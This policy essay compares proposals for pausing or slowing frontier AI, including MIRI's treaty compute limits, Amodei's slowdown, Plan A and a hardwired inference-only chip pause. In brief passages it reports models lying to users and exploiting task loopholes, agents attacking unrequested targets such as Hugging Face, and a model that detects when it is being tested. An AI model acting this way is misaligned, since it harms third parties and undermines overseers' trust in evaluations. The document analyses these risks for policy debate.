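Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest argument is that a government determined to keep a capability scarce will need more power each time a control starts to fail as the technology spreads. It would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary customers' access to capable models on companies' servers, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries. Governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but AI won't be the last powerful digital technology, so a response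 to one danger could turn into permanent control over what people build and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

History only partly supports the fear that emergency powers over technology will grow. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back. However, terrorist attacks following the invention of dynamite helped bring about the expansion of FBI surveillance, which Americans came to accept.

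Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle, because it relies on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime. Resilience spreads the work among hospitals, software companies, health agencies and many others, so one failure matters less, but all of them have to act. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this sort of coordination, and that restricting a few companies is tempting because the president can do it alone. They expect policymakers who don't invest in resilience to end up taking extraordinary measures anyway.

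### Whether interim controls are still needed

Readers discussed this weakness in the comments on the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. One mocked the idea that a properly functioning government is the answer to such a fast-moving technology. Another largely agreed with the essay but thought that "we could need interim nonproliferation moves quite soon", and cited Glasswing as a sign that the time for them might already have come. This reader shared the worry about creeping authoritarianism, but expected some of the windows for building resilience to be very hard to meet.

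The second reader's position is compatible with most of the essay. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. They question how much time, because they think open models are only months behind.

Temporary restrictions on open-weight models are more controversial. After the Mythos announcement, some people called for limits, arguing that digital infrastructure would not be ready by the time an open model with the same abilities appeared. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* objects that this broad recommendation rests on many unknowns and could leave cybersecurity less prepared.

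An interim control also needs a safeguard against becoming permanent. Defenders will often be behind schedule when the term ends, and officials will be tempted to extend it. To guard against this, a law could name the capability it covers, set an end date and require a new vote for any extension. Legislators could also fund the defences in the same law, so that work on them starts by the time the delay does. But if another country publishes an equivalent model during the term, the control will no longer give defenders extra time, and the government will have to decide whether to drop it or seek stronger powers.

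## The case for a halt with no end date

Toner's argument leaves out loss of control, which people who want to halt the most powerful AI indefinitely consider the main danger. They think a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have written a detailed plan for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using existing AI. The paper includes a draft agreement of fifteen articles as an example for negotiators. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign it.

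### Why the agreement sets no date

The halt would give people time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers shape a modern model's goals by training it until it behaves well on the examples they can check, rather than by programming the goals in. Nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. They expect much harder problems in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

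On this view, it becomes safe to resume once somebody has solved alignment and others can confirm the solution. Nobody can say when that will be, since experts disagree about how hard the problem is. The MIRI team thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. It wants governments to be able to wait for decades, though it doesn't predict that they will have to. Governments would probably also want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, and nobody can say when those problems will be solved either.

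Suppose the parties agreed to stop for ten years and solving alignment took fifteen. In year ten they would have to negotiate an extension while companies lobbied against it and rivals prepared to restart. If solving alignment took only four years, parties to an agreement with no end date could still agree to resume then. Leaving out the date puts the burden of winning agreement on whoever wants to end the halt. That makes sense if ending it too early is far worse than ending it too late. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, or who expects AI to cure major diseases within the decade, would put the burden on whoever wants to extend the halt.

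Readers can accept the case without sharing MIRI's pessimism. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, would justify a halt, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power act on much smaller risks.

Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that building more capable ones increases the danger. They also reject racing ahead now and pausing later, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and once such a model exists, governments have to control both how people use it and how they train its successors.

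### What the agreement would restrict

The MIRI team would prefer to limit what AI systems can do. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is a fixed level of capability. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits training compute instead.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
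| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are well below current practice. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement notes that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The agreement would keep developers below a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The team chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and partly to leave a margin for better training methods. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving open-weight models already released.

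In the middle band, a developer would have to show its code and data to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety tests, and some of these could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

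To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under realistic but favourable assumptions, each performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of 100 would reach the upper limit in about four months, so inspectors would have to find quite small clusters. The draft gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate all the clusters it covers, although, according to an appendix, the search for those with 16 to 100 chips is expected to take about two years.

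Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, but a facility would have to switch its chips off if inspectors could not verify what it was doing. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running because, as of August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date. They also warn that monitoring will get harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect.

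### Restrictions on research

Because of algorithmic progress, a ban on large training runs would not be enough for a long halt. The draft therefore also restricts research into:

- more capable or much cheaper general-purpose AI
- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. A ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing as well as the research itself. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so officials could interview them and track their work.

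Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it. Their precedent is the American "born secret" rule of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. The length of the halt matters most for research restrictions. Governments might manage a two-year pause without them if they accepted that the compute limit would become somewhat less effective. Over decades, better methods could make it possible to build dangerous AI on ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

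The halt would also have to cover countries that had not signed. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Under the draft, members would therefore deny chips to outsiders and could act against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. They would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project or bomb its data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to make such threats against one another anyway. Under MIRI's draft, the threat would be part of an agreement, and a council would review each use of it.

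### Changing the limits and leaving the agreement

The numbers in the table are starting points. The technical body would test models trained in the middle band to measure how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute, and could then propose new thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto a change. The veto would prevent one government from relaxing the halt alone, but would also let one government block a necessary tightening. If training methods improved and the two could not agree on a lower threshold, the halt would weaken as developers got more capability from the compute they were allowed.

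An earlier version of the agreement appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Article XV, which the later draft repeats almost word for word, gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a state withdraw, with 12 months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those 12 months, the state must either send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the treaty agency approves or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it remains subject to sanctions or attack if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

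A state that leaves an ordinary arms control treaty regains its freedom to build the weapon. Under this proposal, it would have to give up the means of building advanced AI before it left. The team says it did not readily find a requirement this strong in earlier treaties. Finke wants members to be able to leave on only four months' notice so that they can respond quickly when an outsider starts to catch up. Under MIRI's plan, members would stop the outsider, so they would not need to leave and race it.

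The article would be hard to enforce against a state determined to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. If the United States or China refused to hand over its chips, the other parties would have to risk war with a nuclear power to force it to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

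### How the two drafts differ

The website's full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses the same compute thresholds and 16-chip limit. It differs mostly in who makes the decisions.

| | Treaty on the book's website | MIRI's later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | Initially the United States and China |
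| Changing a threshold | Majority of the council | Either member can veto |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the review | Both countries' inspectors must approve in writing |
| Amending the main text | Every party has to accept, or none object within 90 days of a council recommendation | Consensus of the council |
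| Restricted research | Includes all AI research outside machine learning | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |

The two councils would affect the halt's length differently. Under the website's treaty, a majority could raise the compute limit over American or Chinese objections, but a single small state could block an amendment to end the ban. Under the later agreement, the United States and China could end the halt whenever they both wanted to, and nobody else would have a vote. That reflects the balance of power more realistically, but it also makes the halt depend on two governments, either of which could change its mind after an election or a change of leader.

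The drafts also come with different advice about how to begin. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website advises against smaller steps first, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. The later paper describes a gradual approach. In MIRI's shorter account, the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. In September 2026, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles part of the second step. Neither country has publicly begun negotiating training limits.

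### How the proposers expect it to end

The drafters do not want a permanent halt. The book's website answers "No" to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* because eventually researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or somebody would get around the ban. It also says that such a regime shouldn't last forever. Keeping humanity at its present level would probably require draconian control over what people think and do, and Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a poor choice even without that control. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

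They hope the way out of the halt will be to make people smarter. They think scientists rely too much on trial and error, which won't work if the first failure is fatal. Biotechnology might eventually produce researchers with much better judgement, who would promise to finish an engineering project on time and within budget only if they were going to do so. Such people might get superintelligence right on the first attempt. They mention other possible routes on the website but prefer this one because the technology is beginning to appear and does not itself seriously endanger the world.

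If this plan relied on changing the genes of embryos, the first of these researchers would need at least twenty years to grow up and learn the field. Faster progress would require enhancing adults, and nobody has shown that this can make them much more intelligent. The halt would have to last the whole time, although its supporters expect it to become harder to maintain.

In the later paper, Scher and colleagues suggest a more conventional way out. The parties might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had built up years of success, and then allow a single, globally monitored development project. They leave the exact conditions open, and the duration article includes no condition for relaxing the halt. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but the halt would continue if the conference reached no decision.

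Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to saying that people should never build certain systems. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, he distinguishes AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, and thinks it wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous designs too, such as systems that replicate and evolve, improve themselves autonomously, or try to escape confinement. A ban on such designs has no obvious end date, because progress in alignment would not necessarily make it acceptable to release a system built to escape.

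Even so, Aguirre allows that people may one day choose to build controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as humans in all areas. He also allows that they may let machines run the world if they become convinced that the machines would do it better and treat people well. He wants people to make these choices after a global discussion and with a deep scientific understanding of AI, instead of leaving the decisions to a few competing companies. He and MIRI therefore disagree less about permanence than the word "never" suggests.

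They disagree more about what to restrict in the meantime. Keep the Future Human proposes a starting cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, and a limit on how fast AI systems can run. Aguirre would enforce these limits through features built into the chips, such as a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it, and says the relevant chips already have what a first version needs. MIRI's team thinks features secure enough to resist a capable government would take another two to five years to develop, and wants inspectors in the data centres until then. Aguirre's version would be less intrusive and easier for companies to accept, but it would let AI become considerably more capable before the cap stopped anything.

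### The objection that the halt has no exit plan

Some AI safety researchers agree that governments should control the race but object that MIRI's halt has no exit plan. They would let a supervised project keep building more capable models as long as people could control them, and use those models to speed up safety research. Under MIRI's draft, alignment researchers would mostly have to work with existing models and small new ones, so the work needed to end the halt might slow too. Some of these critics have run wargames of long international regimes, which they report often broke down. If that happened after twenty years, the race could resume with alignment still unsolved.

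Defenders of the halt reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules. Once researchers can present a credible safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe, that body can let them build it. Defenders think a more specific plan would be of little use today, because the people who eventually have to decide will know more. They add that a safety team with a good reason could apply for extra compute. The draft does let the technical body authorise large training runs for safety tests.

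This reply shows that the parties could end the halt legally, but the critics also ask who will do the work that would justify ending it. The website's treaty relies on voluntary contributions to fund alignment research. Under the later agreement, a safety case would have to convince both Washington and Beijing, and a government that expected to fall behind after a restart would have a reason to remain unconvinced. Without adding an end date, MIRI could strengthen its proposal by requiring members to fund alignment research and by guaranteeing safety researchers a share of the monitored chips.

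The critics also point out that once the council starts approving more capable models, the result will look much like the supervised project the critics wanted. The two sides differ mainly over whether to allow such models before alignment is solved. The critics think people can probably control systems somewhat more capable than today's and get useful research out of them. MIRI's team doubts this would work and considers it an irresponsible gamble.

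## The case for a pause of fixed length

A pause of fixed length would expire unless those who wanted more time won agreement to extend it, whereas under MIRI's draft anyone who wanted to end the halt would have to win agreement to do so. People who favour a fixed pause often share MIRI's fear of losing control of AI, but a limit with a set end date is a smaller commitment for the governments that would have to accept it.

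A government that signs for three years knows roughly how much it stands to lose if it has misjudged the danger. It doesn't have to rely on a rival agreeing later that it is time to resume. The public would also give up less than it might seem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow, and that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy. A fixed term would limit how long people had to wait for the benefits of the next models.

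An end date also forces a review, because anyone who wants an extension has to show what the pause has achieved and why extending it would achieve more.

Ideally, the length of a pause would depend on how long the planned work will take. A company that needs eight months to secure its data centres can ask for a pause of that length, but nobody has a comparable schedule for alignment. The main proposals range from six months to about ten years, and most are not strictly fixed.

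### Six months

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. According to Nautilus, they called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". They set no maximum length for the pause, and the labs did not stop.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

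He has a point about alignment research, but a pause can serve other purposes. Governments don't need a dangerous model to study before they draft laws or set up testing agencies. They could have used the time for either task, although six months would have been short.

### An extra year or two

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that the time gained by slowing down was now worth having. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He thinks they could greatly reduce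 the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

Amodei wants companies to achieve this delay of a year or two by training more slowly, not by stopping. How much they would have to slow down depends on how close the critical level is. If it is two years away, developing at half speed adds two years. If it is six months away, half speed adds only six months, and companies would have to slow to a third of their normal speed to gain a full year.

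NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four things he wants companies to do with the time:

- fix operational weaknesses, such as poor monitoring and leaky test environments
- work on alignment
- improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- develop better tests

A company can plan the operational work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is moving over 100 more employees into safety and related work. The time needed for the rest is much harder to estimate. Testing, for example, may be getting harder as models improve. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. A year or two would help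 with all four, but none of them implies that particular length. Amodei's word "even" suggests that he sees it as a modest gain and hasn't calculated how much time the work needs.

In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a stop or pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

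The first reason is strong against a pause by democracies alone but much weaker against one that China joins and inspectors can verify. Amodei doubts that this will happen, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites his view that the higher forms of global agreement are unlikely. The second reason counts more heavily against a long pause than a short one. The main disagreement is over the third. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says Amodei believes that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks acceptable. If so, a year or two of careful work could be enough, but if alignment still needs a scientific breakthrough, that work may not produce one in time.

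Amodei favours capability thresholds instead of a pause. These thresholds would set no maximum delay, because a developer would have to wait until it could produce evidence of safety.

### How much time a delay gains

A six-week delay may not postpone dangerous AI by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has modelled the measures in the November essay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results, which are very uncertain.

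| Measure | Estimated delay to more dangerous AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next main training run | 2–3 days |
| Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period, if it applied throughout the acceleration | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| The proposed legal waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

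Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. UA.News notes that smaller experiments continue, as Amodei acknowledges, and will make up for part of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop again with every generation of models. The estimate for the legal version assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

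Even the strictest of these measures falls well short of a year, and companies are unlikely to go much further alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. Companies face pressure from investors and suppliers too. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

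### What the American lead allows

Lifland welcomes Amodei's proposals but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping in the research. The United States can't slow down for that many years on its own, because its lead over China is far shorter.

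Estimates of the US lead over China are fairly close. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei said US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate as four to eight months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. By any of these estimates, using up the lead would not reliably provide even one year, the shorter end of Amodei's year or two.

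But even if China is six months behind, it could need longer than that to catch up during an American pause, because Chinese companies learn a lot by following American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly says that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up.

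ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. Limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead. Releasing finished models six months later might hardly shrink it, since Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. However, a release delay doesn't slow the developer's internal progress, so it gives alignment researchers little extra time before more dangerous systems exist. It is more useful for preparing defences against misuse.

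These estimates leave room for a pause of perhaps a year, so they support Amodei against the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. They don't support him against Lifland, who thinks the work will take much longer.

### Plan A: a five-year pause within a longer agreement

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. The two governments would then negotiate an international slowdown based on either his group's Plan A or the agreement drafted at MIRI, which he calls Plan S. He would turn to Plan B only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. American companies would then resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the US government tried to slow China down.

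The opening pause has no set length. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes such a pause as a stopgap until there are measures that allow training to resume. A simple way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that this leaves none for safety research. It also studies a variant, suggested by Amodei's argument, in which the freed compute goes to safety work. This would put the time to better use, but regulators would have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, and the two often overlap.

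*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) outlines Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Research becomes transparent. Semafor says the pause aims to give the industry time to put the supports for safe development in place. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers", but that people who want the benefits of growth have to avoid the risks.

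Placing the pause in 2035 has two advantages. The governments would have worked together for six years before they had to enforce the hardest part. Researchers would also have expert-level systems to study, which addresses Amodei's complaint about bacteria. But the world would have to live with those systems for all five years, and anyone who stole one could use its expertise for any purpose.

It is less clear why the pause should last five years. Lifland's stated goal is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and 2040 is a guess about when people will meet that condition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds however productive safety research turns out to be, within the range a regulator can't rule out. By that standard, a five-year pause doesn't guarantee Lifland's goal unless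 the regulator can rule out that the research will take longer.

A pause may also become harder to enforce before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the number of chips keeps growing while both sides comply. A training run that would take a cheating country a year at the start might take three months once it has four times as many chips, so the other side has less time to notice and respond. In the paper's model, halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last through month 31.8, a little over half of Plan A's 60 months, while doubling the cost makes cooperation unworkable from the start. These numbers depend on the payoffs the model assumes, but they suggest that a five-year pause needs cheap, reliable inspections or some limit on the supply of chips.

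### The hardwired pause: about ten years

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed limiting the chips themselves, in what they call a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the idea to Nautilus.

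Inference-only chips rely on the difference between training a model and running it, which engineers call inference. Inference uses the model's weights to produce an answer and leaves them unchanged. Training also requires working out how each weight should change and updating it, repeatedly. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. Some designs build an approved model's weights into the circuits, so the chip can run only that model.

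Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would find and register the existing training chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was using them for training. As inference-only chips became plentiful, owners would retire the training chips. People could keep using AI, and probably use more of it, but companies could not practically train a successor to today's best models. Recursive self-improvement through training new models would stop too, since an AI system would face the same hardware limits as a human developer.

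Holliday describes the result as a "temporary but durable" stop. It is temporary because factories could make training chips again. But once the old chips were gone, a government that changed its mind would have to produce a new stock before it could resume training, and other countries would probably notice. An ordinary ban on training lacks this protection because the hardware stays in the data centres, ready for use.

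Governments could enforce a production limit because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. The Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, notes that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing chips and depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own but, according to Fithian, still needs components from abroad. He thinks outsiders could slow a superpower that refused to join, but that getting it to agree would be far easier. The paper therefore assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check that the other has done so.

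A pause may be hardest to verify at the beginning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimated that they would take one to four years. It warned that some existing inference chips could probably be adapted for training without much effort, so manufacturers would have to design future ones to be bad at training. Until enough of those chips exist, governments would have to rely on verification tools that Fithian acknowledges are not yet solid.

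He expects the scale of frontier training to make up for this. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and a cheat would have to disguise that much activity as something else. The length of the pause therefore depends on progress in training efficiency. If better methods cut the compute for such a run tenfold, it would take 10,000 chips, which inspectors could still hope to find. After a thousandfold cut it would take 100, and the remaining old chips might be enough. Stopping production limits the stock of training chips but doesn't stop anyone from improving methods on a small scale. Mint's article says the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on such gains.

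Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against relying mainly on checks that chips are used only to run permitted models. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder but lets some training continue. Plan A would use both, starting with inference-only checks and moving to verified training later. Under a hardwired pause, governments could make the same switch only if they kept some training chips under supervision.

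The article bases the ten-year length mainly on an estimate of how long governments could sustain a pause. That is a sensible way to set an upper limit, but it doesn't show that ten years are necessary or would be enough. The article presents the main benefit as avoiding overwhelming disruption to society and national security while keeping the economic gains from existing models, and it leaves policymakers to decide whether to pause at all. A pause could greatly delay medical progress. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The pause might cover that whole period, and any cures found with AI during it would have to come from existing models.

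If the pause is also meant to allow time for alignment research, researchers will need to train models to test whether new methods produce the behaviour they want. Mint's article suggests scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could use training chips openly for declared projects. Alignment research may stall during a ten-year pause if these preserves are too small, but if they are large enough to train frontier models, inspectors will have to monitor a new AI race.

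## How fast AI progress weakens controls

A hardwired pause would last only until better training methods let a small, hidden stock of old chips do the work of a large one. Other controls on AI weaken for similar reasons, and the faster they weaken, the shorter the time they can be worth keeping.

### Why old abilities get cheaper while new ones cost more

Toner's case rests on the fact that a given ability gets cheaper even while the most advanced models get more expensive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the reasoning in a simple model, adapted from an earlier analysis of AI that learns from less data. A developer invests a sum of money, i. Hardware prices determine how many operations, b, the money buys, and the developer's methods determine the performance, p, that those operations produce:

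b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

As AI development becomes more efficient, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let a given sum buy better performance, and this helps the biggest spenders too.

Choussat's example of the 1,000 chips shows both effects. In practice the leaders can pull even further ahead, because they also spend more each year. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

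The access effect has been large. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

The leading developers keep their advantage only where better performance is still useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves their accuracy much. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling, and expect smaller developers to catch up as the leaders approach one.

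Some useful AI abilities have never required much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop bioweapons. A compute threshold designed for general-purpose models would not cover such a tool, even if training methods never improved.

### What makes an ability cheaper

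Algorithmic progress, which weakens limits on chips and training compute, can be fast. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations per dollar doubled about every two years on the chips used for machine learning. A rule written in FLOP still permits the same number of operations, but more people can afford them. This trend multiplies the savings from needing less compute. Halving the compute every nine months cuts costs 2.5-fold each year, and cheaper hardware adds a factor of about 1.4, so the total cost falls about 3.6-fold a year. The ImageNet cost fell at almost exactly this rate. For AI models in general, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a given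 capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

Copying from a stronger model (distillation) saves a follower much of the work. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from while using only 3% of the original's training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Compute estimates usually count only the smaller model's training, so distilled models look extremely efficient. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it helps followers much more than it helps the leader.

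Copying may also transfer some skills better than others. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, although it was the best open-weight model they had tested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One possible reason is that a model that refuses to write attack code produces no examples of it for copies to be trained on. If so, refusals would slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as stopping individual users.

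Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more compute at the time of use. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before they reply. Epoch AI's article estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. Some of the compute is then used for answering instead of training, so a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. A company can still control this use on its own servers, but nobody can control it on a private machine.

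For an attacker, the cost of each AI answer may be too small to matter. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites a paper in which using AI to develop a working cyberattack cost about $24 per success. The post also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the price of achieving a given score on AI tests fell five- to tenfold a year.

### How fast training requirements fall

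The most commonly quoted estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, which used data from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. According to Kembery, the paper's original estimate was a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months, which is equivalent to a 1.9- to 4.8-fold fall each year. Newer data widened the interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold, although the central estimate stayed at threefold.

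In a later paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a sixfold fall. Individual AI tests become too easy within a few years, so they combined 38 tests and 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = s × ln(compute) + q

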